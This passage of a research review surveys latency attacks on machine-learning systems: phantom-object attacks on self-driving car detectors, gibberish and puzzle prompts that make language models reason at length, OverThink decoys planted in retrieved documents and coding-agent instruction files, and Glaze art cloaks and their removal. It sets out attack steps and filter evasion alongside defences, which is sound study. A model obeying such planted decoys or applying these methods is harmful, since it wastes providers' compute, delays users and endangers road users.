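where T₀ is the fixed cost, N is the number of candidates that the hardware can handle at no extra cost, and a depends on the hardware. Groundswell's figures fit this fairly well. If T₀ is 1.7 milliseconds, the curve passes through 30.7 milliseconds at 19,000 candidates and the two parts meet at N, then N is about 4,500. The formula then predicts 25.5 milliseconds for 17,300 candidates and 14.4 for 13,000. Xia and colleagues measured 23.8 and 11.6. On this estimate, an attacker who raises the count from 101 to 4,500 gains nothing, although the number of possible comparisons has already grown 2,000-fold.

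These attacks are more effective on slower hardware. *Overload* (2023), which introduced another attack on NMS, notes that NMS takes negligible time on high-end graphics chips but becomes critical on edge devices, the small computers built into machines. On one such device, the Jetson Orin NX, a detector under attack processed 13 frames a second. The training method in *Can't Slow me Down* brought it back up to 43 frames a second.

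### What Groundswell hides

Xia and colleagues wanted to slow the detector without stopping it from finding real objects. In pictures from a car, most objects are near the middle, with sky above and road below. The middle 30% of the picture contained over 71% of the objects. Groundswell therefore puts its phantoms only above and below a horizontal band across the middle. The attacker chooses what share of the real objects the band should contain, and training adjusts the band's height to match.

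The table gives results on YOLOv5s for three Groundswell settings and for earlier attacks that Xia and colleagues ran for comparison. DetStorm was designed for use with a projector, but they tested it here on image files.

| Attack | Candidates | NMS time | Total time | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Groundswell, no protected band | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
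| Groundswell, target 40% | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
| Groundswell, target 80% | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| Phantom Sponges, moderate protection | 15,500 | 16.9 ms | 29.3 ms | 45.6% |
| Phantom Sponges, strong protection | 13,300 | 12.8 ms | 24.9 ms | 62.9% |
| Overload | 15,400 | 19.1 ms | 31.0 ms | 4.5% |
| DetStorm | 19,800 | 28.5 ms | 41.1 ms | 2.2% |

Xia and colleagues take 30 milliseconds as the limit on a detector's processing time in highly automated driving. Groundswell's strongest setting pushes the detector past that limit, but the detector then misses more than four out of five real objects. At the stealthiest setting, the detector still finds 64% of them but stays within the limit. No attack in the table pushes the detector past 30 milliseconds while preserving at least half of the objects. Groundswell offers about the same trade-off as Phantom Sponges,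 and its advantage is that each round of training takes a fifth of the time.

Even the strongest setting took only 18.2 milliseconds on YOLOv8s and 20.9 milliseconds on YOLOv11s, two newer detectors. Gu and colleagues report that YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 candidates to NMS, compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5. That lowers the maximum number of comparisons from about 312 million to 32 million.

The 30-millisecond limit is debatable. Gu and colleagues argue that no single deadline applies to all driverless cars, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and how the car is controlled. At 50 km/h, a car travels 36 centimetres in the extra 26 milliseconds of the strongest setting.

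"Stealthy" in the title of the Groundswell paper refers to the detector's output, not to whether a person could see the pattern. All the settings have the same budget, an ℓ2 norm of 70 on a 640 by 640 pixel picture. If the attack uses the whole budget and spreads it evenly over the picture, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 16/255. The setting that preserves the most objects leaves about 40% of the picture alone, so the same budget allows a typical change of about 21/255 in the rest. Hiding the effect on the output better may therefore make the pattern more visible.

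Xia and colleagues call the altered picture "virtually indistinguishable from the original to the human eye", but they did not test this on people. The claim is doubtful for changes of these sizes, since images altered by the transfer attack MI-FGSM already scored poorly on most measures of image quality with a typical change of about 11.5/255.

Nobody in a driverless taxi watches the detector's boxes, so only other software is likely to check the output. A program could detect that a car has vanished since a moment ago, and preserving real objects helps an attack pass that check. But the share of real objects still found doesn't measure the phantoms, which also appear in the output because NMS failed to delete them. Software that counts objects would find hundreds of extra cars, and a timer would detect the delay even if the output looked normal.

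### Projecting phantoms onto the street

Xia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the Groundswell pattern on a sticker over the camera lens or project it in front of the car, but they tested it only on image files. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues (2025) object to patterns that need to fill most of the camera's view, because an attacker who can do that could simply cover the camera.

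*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the first physical attempt, a printed pattern from an attack called Daedalus, achieved little. The pattern was 21.5 centimetres wide and had to be within 1.8 metres of the camera, where anyone could see it. It took between 22 and 39 minutes to generate and stopped working if the scene changed. The longest processing time it produced was 0.03 seconds, no longer than normal.

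Both groups used projectors instead. Muller and colleagues' attack, DetStorm, works in this way:

1. Before the attack, compute a separate pattern for each kind of surface, such as roads, cars and buildings, that creates as many phantoms as possible on it.
2. On the street, film the scene with a camera and divide the picture into those surfaces, leaving out any that a projector cannot reach, such as the sky.
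3. Look up the pattern for each surface and join the patterns into one image.
4. Project the image onto the scene, and update it as things move.

In simulated physical tests, DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average. In tests with a real projector, it delayed the results by up to 8.1 seconds. A delay of 0.27 seconds was enough for the attack to cause collisions in a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system.

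SlowPerception, an attack by Ma and colleagues, is designed to use a projector on a nearby vehicle or drone. It caused delays averaging 2.5 seconds across several driving systems, scenes and types of hardware. In two driving simulators, it caused failures such as collisions or missed stop signs in an average of 97% of cases, while earlier attacks caused none.

| Delay | Source | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
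|---|---|---|
| 0.026 s | Groundswell, strongest setting | 0.36 m |
| 0.27 s | DetStorm, smallest delay that caused simulated collisions | 3.8 m |
| 2.5 s | SlowPerception, average | 35 m |
| 8.1 s | DetStorm, longest | 113 m |

These delays are far longer than NMS alone could explain on a desktop graphics chip, where DetStorm's method added only 26 milliseconds in Xia and colleagues' test. Slower hardware probably accounts for some of the difference. Some also comes from the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. It compares each box detected in a new frame with each object it has stored, and it keeps objects for a while after they disappear in case they were only hidden.

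Phantoms that come and go therefore pile up in the tracker's memory. If a detector reports at most 300 objects per frame and the tracker keeps lost ones for 30 frames, up to 9,000 could accumulate. Gu and colleagues cite measurements, taken on an edge device, of an earlier attack on trackers called SlowTrack. It raised the average number of objects in memory from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds.

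Ma and colleagues exploit this memory to hide the attack from other software. A tracker reports only objects currently classed as active, so phantoms in its memory can slow it down without appearing in its output. They consider this stealthier than earlier attacks, which fill the output with phantoms. However, Muller and colleagues explain that a pattern projected onto the street cannot be very faint, because it has to show up against daylight, headlights and street lamps. They try to keep it dim, partly because a brighter projector costs more, but they set no upper limit on brightness. People nearby could presumably see a shifting pattern on the road and parked cars, though they might take it for an advertisement or a light show.

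*TrackFlood* (2026) measured the effect of a more visible pattern directly, though only on image files. It attacks trackers fed by newer detectors that don't use NMS. According to Gu and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255 and one common tracker, the whole process took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, and every frame still met a deadline of 33 milliseconds. At 32/255, it took up to 13.5 times as long with another tracker, and every frame missed the deadline. The faint version was nearly harmless, but removing NMS does not protect a car against the strong one.

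### Tests under more realistic conditions

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. Monteuuis and colleagues tested the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges. The full evaluation, which Gu and colleagues describe in detail, covers 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms and 3 datasets.

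An attack built for one YOLO model did not work on other versions, or even on other sizes of the same version. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly which model a car uses. The reusable perturbations also failed on pictures from a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes, but they still worked after the model was converted to other file formats. Each of three different kinds of defence removed the effect of all four attacks on the number of objects the detector reported.

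Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial boxes rather than timing every attack on every platform. They then worked out how many boxes an attack would need to use up the time that driving software has available, which they put at 100 to 500 milliseconds. No attack could produce enough boxes to do this on graphics chips. Groundswell's figures agree, since the formula fitted above gives about 53 milliseconds for the full 25,000 candidates that YOLOv5 allows. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor, though, YOLOv5 could take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's lower limit on candidates kept it under half a second.

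Gu and colleagues accept most of these findings but criticise the main countermeasure, which lowers the maximum number of objects that the detector may report from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number reported fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, but the limit would have kept it to 10 or fewer under any attack. The limit applies only after NMS has made its comparisons, so it does not make NMS faster. It gives the tracker some protection but makes the detector omit real objects. On unaltered pictures, the detector reported 5 objects with the limit and 6 without it, and it would omit far more on a street with 20 pedestrians.

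Limiting the candidates before NMS would protect both steps, just as a cap on computation protects a language model from sponge text. An unaltered picture had about 101 candidates in the Groundswell tests, so a limit of 4,000 would leave ample room and stay below the estimated threshold at which NMS slows down. A detector that keeps the most confident boxes would discard phantoms first and should keep most real objects, because Groundswell's training raises phantoms to the confidence threshold but does not reward higher confidence. An attacker who knew about the limit could train for higher confidence, but the maximum number of comparisons would be the same.

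The evaluation covers projector attacks less thoroughly. Monteuuis and colleagues left out DetStorm, citing a lack of public code, although the DetStorm paper, which Monteuuis co-wrote, gives an address for the code. They argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they did not measure this. They also studied NMS but not the tracker, where SlowPerception has most of its effect. However, both projector attacks were designed mainly with full knowledge of the car's detector, and according to Gu and colleagues, none of the perception attacks in their comparison has had a full road test.

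### The cone compared with the projector

| | Cone on the bonnet | Projected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and equipment | A cone and a few seconds beside the car | A camera, a projector, a good model of the car's detector and the expertise to attack it |
| Evidence that it works | Protesters stopped cars from two companies on several nights | Real projectors delayed the software, but crashes happened only in simulators |
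| Duration | Until a technician resets the car | As long as the projector stays aimed at what the car sees |
| Risk of being caught | Passers-by and the car's cameras can see the person, but only briefly | The equipment has to stay near the car throughout |

For someone who only wants to stop a car, the cone is better in almost every way. The protesters did not need to know which detector a car used, how its camera was mounted or how bright the street was, all of which can make a projected pattern fail. They could also leave at once, and the car stayed disabled. A sticker on the lens would last as long, but putting it there also means walking up to the car, and there is less evidence that it would work. The evidence for cones comes from reports on the protest, not a controlled trial, and companies may have changed their software since 2023.

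Whether a late detection stops a car depends on how the car is programmed to respond. If its software detects that results are arriving late, the car may pull over, and the attacker has used much more effort to do roughly what a cone does. Otherwise the car drives on with outdated information about the road, which is how the simulated cars crashed. Only an attacker who wants a crash has a strong reason to prefer the projector, and that attacker needs to hide the delay from the car's software more than the pattern from people in the street.

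## Making language models answer slowly

The attacks on a car's detector had to overload the steps after the neural network because the network's own workload is fixed. In a language model, the network's workload grows with the length of the output. Like the translators in the sponge tests, the model writes one token at a time, each requiring another pass through the network, until it produces an end-of-sequence marker or reaches a length limit. An attacker can therefore make the network do more work by delaying the marker. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list attacks of this kind from 2022 and 2023 on translation, captioning and speech recognition systems.

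Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the cost per token. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. They can run to many thousands, and providers often hide them from the user.

The formula is only approximate because each token depends on all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more work. However, much of the work in each pass is the same for every token. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, timed BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures. It took 0.39 seconds to write 9 tokens and 7.97 seconds to write 227, or 44 and 35 milliseconds per token, so the time grew almost linearly at these lengths. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large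 Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives quadratic growth as the general rule, like the number of comparisons in NMS, which would hold if the work for each token were proportional to its position.

### Text has no faint changes

An attacker can change a pixel's value by as little as 2/255, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. The invisible characters and look-alike letters mentioned earlier are a partial exception, because they change the tokens without changing what a reader sees. Any other change is visible in the text, so whether anyone notices it depends on who reads it. Perhaps nobody else reads the prompts that attackers send to a chatbot themselves, but a web page's owner and visitors might read text planted there.

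The lack of small steps also makes the attacker's search harder. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient shows how to adjust those numbers, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match any token the attacker could type.

### Gibberish prompts

Dong and colleagues get around this in an attack called Engorgio by working with blends of tokens:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary a weight at every position, in both the prompt and the expected answer.
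2. Blend the embeddings according to the weights and pass the result to the model.
3. Add up the probability of the end-of-sequence marker at every position, plus a penalty for sequences that the model finds hard to predict.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the weights so that this total falls, and return to step 2, for at most 300 rounds.
5. Choose a token for each of the first 32 positions according to the final weights, and use these as the prompt.

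The method requires full access to the model. Dong and colleagues tested it on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The first two models in the table only continue a text, while the others were also trained to follow instructions. Lengths are in tokens and include the prompt.

| Model | Limit | Ordinary prompts | Sponge text | Engorgio | Engorgio outputs that reached the limit |
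|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,278 | 2,019 | 95% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 901 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 285 | 3,952 | 95% |
| Koala | 1,024 | 358 | 432 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 600 | 789 | 60% |

Sponge text had no effect on the language model Samantha, although it had made older translation models many times slower. Dong and colleagues explain that sponge text worked by packing more tokens into the input, which adds less computation in models without the translation models' separate encoder.

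The results for instruction-following models depend on a low temperature, which makes a model choose less randomly among likely tokens. When Dong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of StableLM's outputs that reached the limit fell from 98% to 33%. Sometimes the model replied that it did not understand. Putting a readable request for a long answer in front of the gibberish made the prompt look more natural and brought the share back up to 83%.

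Dong and colleagues also rented a server, installed StableLM on it and simulated a group of users sharing it. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to make the others wait much longer. The ordinary requests took no longer to process, but they had to queue behind the attackers' requests.

### Why filters catch gibberish more easily

A provider can have a language model score how improbable each prompt is. The usual score is perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

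perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text's perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 1/10, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1/10,000, as might happen in a string of unrelated word fragments. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the first text and block the second. It would also block some honest users, such as someone who pastes in a list of part numbers.

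Perplexity is an average, so adding fluent text to gibberish lowers the score. In this example, 32 fluent tokens followed by 32 gibberish ones would score √(10 × 10,000), or about 316, and pass. A filter that scored short stretches separately would still catch the second half. But no perplexity filter could catch a prompt that is fluent throughout, because no part of it is improbable.

Dong and colleagues report that a perplexity filter strict enough to stop Engorgio raises too many false alarms, because legitimate requests vary so much. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with GPT-4o, which they used to judge whether a prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. This combination caught every Engorgio prompt without flagging any ordinary one. But the ordinary prompts were all well-formed short factual questions or mathematics contest problems. A real service also receives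 computer code, typing errors and mixtures of languages, so the test probably understates the rate of false alarms.

### Puzzles in plain language

ReasoningBomb, the attack by Liu and colleagues, uses short puzzles in ordinary language that take a reasoning model a long time to work through. They trained a small reasoning model to write the puzzles. In each round:

1. The small model writes eight puzzles.
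2. A predictor examines the internal state of a known reasoning model after it has read each puzzle, and estimates how long that model would reason.
3. Puzzles earn a higher reward for a longer estimate and for differing from the other seven. Those over the length limit earn nothing.
4. Training makes high-scoring puzzles more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the way the small model originally wrote.

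The penalty keeps the puzzles fluent. The predictor saves time, because running a target model to the end took 23 to 191 seconds per puzzle, and the best puzzles took longest.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of tokens each model wrote, with ReasoningBomb puzzles limited to 256 tokens.

| Prompts | All ten models | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
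|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 | 1,232 | 401 | 781 |
| Contest mathematics | 11,926 | 2,222 | 9,591 | 11,534 |
| Puzzles by an untrained model | 13,904 | 6,400 | 20,465 | 15,949 |
| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 | 6,783 | 24,701 | 21,646 |

ReasoningBomb puzzles take 16 times as much computation to answer as factual questions, but only 1.6 times as much as contest problems. They take 35% more than puzzles written by a language model with no special training, and only 6% more on GPT-5. An attacker can therefore get most of the effect by asking an ordinary chatbot for hard puzzles. Similarly, nearly plain pictures did about as well as optimised sponge images.

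The similarity to honest hard questions also explains why the filters fail. Liu and colleagues added an output check in which GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the target's response. These are the shares flagged when the target was Qwen3-32B:

| Prompts | Tokens written | Flagged by input | Flagged by output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
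| Contest mathematics | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Puzzles by an untrained model | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The combined check flagged 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles and 1.1% of ordinary contest problems, so it barely distinguished between them. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the contest had only 30 problems, each run three times, and 1.1% probably represents one response out of 90. Engorgio needs access to the target, which it did not have in this test, so its short outputs here don't show that it is weak.

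Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on a server that handles one request at a time. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response and 10% malicious requests, the attacker took 64.3% of the computing time and the number of honest requests served per minute fell by half. In general, if a share p of requests is malicious and each takes r times as much work as an honest one, the attacker's share of the work is

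pr / (pr + 1 − p).

The honest requests in the test were all short factual questions, which makes r large. If the honest users had asked contest problems instead, r would have been about 1.6 and the attacker's share only 15%.

A limit of about 4,000 tokens reduced the attacker's share of computing time to 27.4%. The same kind of cap was proposed against sponge text, but here it would cut off Qwen3-32B's output on the average contest problem about a third of the way through. A cap is less likely to cut off a good translation, because its length is easier to predict than that of a good proof.

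### Text planted where a model will read it

Many applications give a language model web pages or other documents to read before it answers. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) shows how a third party can exploit this by planting a time-consuming decoy problem in a document that the application will retrieve. The accompanying text gives the model a reason to solve the decoy but keep it out of the answer. A user who asks an ordinary question then waits longer than usual for an ordinary answer.

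An easier problem can be a better decoy than a harder one. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo. The main tests used planning problems with numerical rewards, which also have many such steps.

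They put the same general-purpose decoy into the documents for two question sets, FreshQA, which comes with long web articles, and SQuAD, which comes with short passages. The table gives the increase in reasoning tokens, a proxy for the delay, and the accuracy without and with the decoy.

| Model | FreshQA, increase | Accuracy | SQuAD, increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13× | 91% → 95% | 46× | 100% → 100% |
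| DeepSeek-R1 | 6× | 89% → 87% | 20× | 100% → 100% |
| o3-mini | 4× | 88% → 84% | 35× | 100% → 100% |
| o4-mini | 9× | 78% → 77% | 36× | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 6× | 84% → 80% | 20× | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 13× | 76% → 72% | 39× | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 5× | 78% → 83% | 20× | 97% → 98% |
| Grok | 11× | 73% → 70% | 27× | 100% → 90% |
| Mistral | 3× | 60% → 60% | 13× | 99% → 98% |

The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every kind of question. The increase on SQuAD was 46-fold mostly because those questions are easy, and o1 normally used only 160 tokens on them.

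Accuracy held up less well on murder mysteries, which require combining clues from a long story. It fell by 2 to 14 percentage points for eight of the nine models. With only 50 mysteries, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the decoy somewhat impairs difficult reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues also scored whether answers kept to the user's question. Nearly all did with the general-purpose decoy, but stronger decoys lowered the score. On DeepSeek-R1, a simple decoy multiplied the amount of reasoning by 5.8, and the answers scored 100%. An optimised decoy, tied to the document's subject, multiplied it by 23.3, and the score fell to 80%. On GPT-5, the increase went from 6.4 to 27.7 times and the score from 100% to 90%. This attack therefore also has a trade-off between effectiveness and visibility, because stronger decoys are more likely to show in the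 answer.

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, also read documents. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in instruction files, program code and project descriptions. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. But the agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoys, and a developer might notice those files in the project folder.

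The planted text is easier to spot than the answer, though three commercial or open guardrails designed to detect malicious instructions missed it. Kumar and colleagues expect that a check for puzzles unrelated to the rest of the page would find the general-purpose decoy. Having another model rewrite each document first removed the extra reasoning caused by that decoy, but accuracy was only 50%, compared with 60% for unaltered documents and no defence. They also suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model receives any retrieved text, so that the attacker could not influence it.

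*OverThink*'s experiments start with the decoy already in the model's input, so they do not show how often a real search would retrieve the attacker's page. *CODE* (2026) tries to address this limitation by planting contradictions in the collection of documents that a system searches.

An attack designed for one channel can work poorly in another. When Kumar and colleagues put ReasoningBomb into retrieved text, o1's reasoning grew by only about a tenth, and its score for staying on the question fell by half. When Liu and colleagues used OverThink as a direct prompt on Qwen3-32B, the model produced 2,556 tokens, compared with 19,698 under ReasoningBomb, and their filter flagged 10% of the OverThink prompts.

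### Faint changes to a picture

When a model accepts images, the attacker can again change pixels within a set limit. Gao and colleagues altered photographs so that four such models wrote long descriptions of them. With full access to each model, they ran 1,000 rounds of PGD, the repeated gradient method described earlier. They optimized the images to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence marker, make the model less certain of each token and make the tokens more varied. The last two aims steer the model away from its usual short caption, which would otherwise lead it to stop.

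With a budget of 8/255, descriptions of photographs from the MS-COCO collection became 7.9 times as long on average. The increase ranged from 2.2 times for InstructBLIP to 32 times for BLIP. Random noise had almost no effect. Gao and colleagues also varied the budget for BLIP-2, which normally writes 8 or 9 tokens:

| Budget ε | Tokens, MS-COCO | Delay | LPIPS | Tokens, ImageNet | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
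| 2/255 | 92 | 3.1 s | 0.004 | 104 | 0.004 |
| 4/255 | 141 | 4.6 s | 0.012 | 147 | 0.013 |
| 8/255 | 227 | 8.0 s | 0.036 | 251 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 251 | 8.4 s | 0.088 | 273 | 0.086 |
| 32/255 | 287 | 9.1 s | 0.161 | 322 | 0.158 |

Even the smallest budget makes the MS-COCO descriptions ten times as long. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 adds only 27% to the length but makes the change much more visible, with LPIPS more than four times as high.

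An altered picture may look normal, but the model's description of it is visibly wrong. When BLIP described altered MS-COCO photographs, 80% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 11% for unaltered photographs. Someone who asks for a caption and receives a page about imaginary objects will know something has gone wrong, though perhaps not that the picture caused it. OverThink has the opposite weakness, because its planted text is visible but the model's answers seldom reveal the attack.

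Kumar and colleagues tried a visible alternative that requires no access to the model. They added labels, artistic styles or unrelated objects to pictures and asked simple questions about the main subject. Reasoning tokens rose 2.7-fold for Kimi K2.6, 2.2-fold for GPT-5 and 1.5-fold for Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 altered pictures. The changes, though visible, could pass for ordinary design choices.

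### Who pays for the extra tokens

An attacker who buys model output by the token pays for their own attack. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5, so an average ReasoningBomb response from that model costs the attacker about 7 cents. Engorgio and ReasoningBomb make more sense against free services and flat subscriptions, which limit the number of messages but not the computation each one requires. The provider then pays for the extra computation, and other users have to wait.

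An attacker who wants to use up a provider's capacity doesn't need to disguise the prompts from other users, who never see them. Gibberish works if the provider has no filter and the attacker can open new accounts faster than the provider closes them. If the provider has a filter, the prompts have to look ordinary to the filtering software.

OverThink typically raises costs for the application's developer, who pays the model's provider by the token, while users pay a fixed fee or nothing. The attacker pays only to plant the text, but does damage only while people keep using the application and it keeps retrieving the page. On GPT-5, the simple decoy adds about 3,000 tokens to each answer, which costs the developer $30 a day if the application retrieves the page 1,000 times a day. The strongest decoy adds about 15,000 tokens and costs $150 a day, but it also leaves more traces in the answers.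 If those traces lead someone to remove the page in less than a fifth of the time, the stronger decoy does less damage in total.

A correct answer hides the attack from users, but developers can still detect it in their usage records. Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor of answer quality may miss such an attack unless it also tracks signals such as time. A developer who recorded reasoning tokens per question would see GPT-5's average rise from about 560 to 3,600 on the affected page.

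## Protecting artworks from image generators

An image generator can learn to imitate a living artist from about 20 of the artist's pictures. A forger downloads a public general-purpose model, such as Stable Diffusion, and continues its training on those pictures, with the artist's name in every caption. After this step, called fine-tuning, the model can draw any subject in roughly that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

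Artists who live on commissions have to show their work online to find customers. Of the artists in the *Glaze* survey who posted work online, 53% expected to reduce or remove it because of AI imitation, and 55% of those thought this would significantly affect their careers. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago therefore built Glaze, a free program that adds a cloak to a picture before the artist publishes it. If the cloak works, a model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures learns a style different from the artist's.

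### How Glaze works

Before Stable Diffusion learns from a picture, an encoder, Φ, condenses it into a shorter list of numbers, its features. A cloak must change these features. Earlier cloaks, designed against face recognition, shift all of them indiscriminately. Because a generator's features represent objects, positions and colours as well as style, much of the limited change such a cloak can make is unrelated to style. When Shan and colleagues adapted three earlier cloaking systems to artworks, artists rated the best one successful only 41.0% of the time.

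Glaze instead steers the picture towards a version of itself in another style:

1. Choose a target style T. Glaze ranks candidate styles by how far their average features lie from the artist's own, and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The tests used 1,119 candidates.
2. Have a generator redraw the artwork x in style T with the same subject and layout. The result is Ω(x, T).
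3. Alter the original so that its features approach those of the redrawn version.

The two pictures have the same content, so the difference between their features is mostly style. The problem is to

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(Ω(x, T)) over all δ with LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p.

The budget p limits the LPIPS score instead of the largest pixel change. In practice, Glaze minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0).

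The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the budget and grows once the cloak exceeds it, at a rate set by α. A cloak can therefore exceed the budget slightly if that moves the features enough. Cloaking one picture took an average of 1.2 minutes on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The standard budget is 0.05. For a rough comparison, Gao and colleagues' altered photographs, which made models write long descriptions, scored about 0.04 at 8/255 and 0.09 at 16/255.

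A classifier's output changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, but a generator's output changes gradually with its features. Shan and colleagues argue that even a small shift in those features can therefore help the artist. For example, a forger who wants realistic portraits has little use for one with some of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes.

### What artists would accept

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists about Glaze. Each saw three random pairs of original and cloaked pictures and said whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. To judge the protection, artists compared four generated imitations with four originals. The protection rate is the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". A follow-up survey of 151 of the artists covered harder cases.

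| Budget p | Protection rated successful | Willing to post the cloaked picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cloak) | 4.6% | |
| 0.03 | | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 32.8% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the rate of successful protection by 2.8 percentage points but reduces the share of artists willing to post cloaked work by about 59 points. If willingness to post is unrelated to how well the cloak works for a particular artist, about 920 of 1,000 artists would use the weaker cloak and 858 would be protected. With the stronger cloak, 328 would use it and 315 would be protected. On these figures, the weaker cloak is the better default.

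A third of the artists would accept a change that Shan and colleagues describe as clearly visible. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." This artist was assuming that the protection works. Artists who learned that a forger could remove the cloak might accept only a smaller change.

The survey also leaves out the people who view and pay for the pictures. An artist comparing two versions side by side can see what the cloak changed and knows its purpose, but an art director sees only the cloaked version and may miss the change or take the speckle for poor workmanship. Artists who campaign against image generators helped to distribute the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually willing to make sacrifices. *My Art My Choice* (2023) describes another cloaking tool, which lets artists choose the strength of the protection. This allows for their different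 tastes, but they still have to guess how customers will react.

Protection also degrades the look of some styles more than others. At the same perturbation budget, speckle is more visible on the flat colours of a cartoon than in a textured oil painting.

### How forgers can remove a cloak

Shan and colleagues tested several countermeasures against Glaze at the standard budget. When the forger added random noise to the cloaked pictures or compressed them as JPEGs, artists still rated the protection successful at least 87.4% of the time. A model trained on noisy pictures produces noisy pictures, and the artists counted poor imitations as successes for Glaze. Cleaning up the imitations with a denoiser or an upscaler, which enlarges a picture and fills in detail, lowered the rate only to 85.3%.

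Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got much better imitations by cleaning the pictures before training. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, has two steps:

1. Add random noise to the cloaked picture.
2. Run it through the Stable Diffusion upscaler, which learned from noisy pictures and can remove noise of a known strength.

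Adding noise alone leaves the cloak in place, and upscaling alone leaves it mostly in place. Using both removed the cloak and the noise. Compressing the picture as a JPEG before upscaling works less well, because the upscaler magnifies the compression damage.

They tested Glaze and two similar tools. Mist steers the features towards those of an unrelated image, while Anti-DreamBooth makes it harder for the generator to reconstruct the picture during fine-tuning. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 cloaked pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Five people recruited online then compared each image with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work, and chose the better image for quality and for style. A score of 50% would mean that the cloak made no difference, and 0% that it spoiled the imitation every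 time. These are averages of the quality and style scores:

| What the forger does | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the cloaked pictures as they are | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Adds noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Partly redraws them with a generator (DiffPure) | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Uses a more complex method with access to the model (IMPRESS++) | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
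| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Tries the last four and keeps the best image | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods produce images indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they picked the best of the four images according to the judges' votes, which favours images that were lucky in the voting. The four methods averaged about 35% against Glaze. If every vote had an independent 35% chance of favouring the forger, picking the highest-scoring image afterwards would by itself give a score of about 50% or more. A real forger can choose by eye too, but the results for noisy upscaling are better evidence, and in those the artist keeps a little protection.

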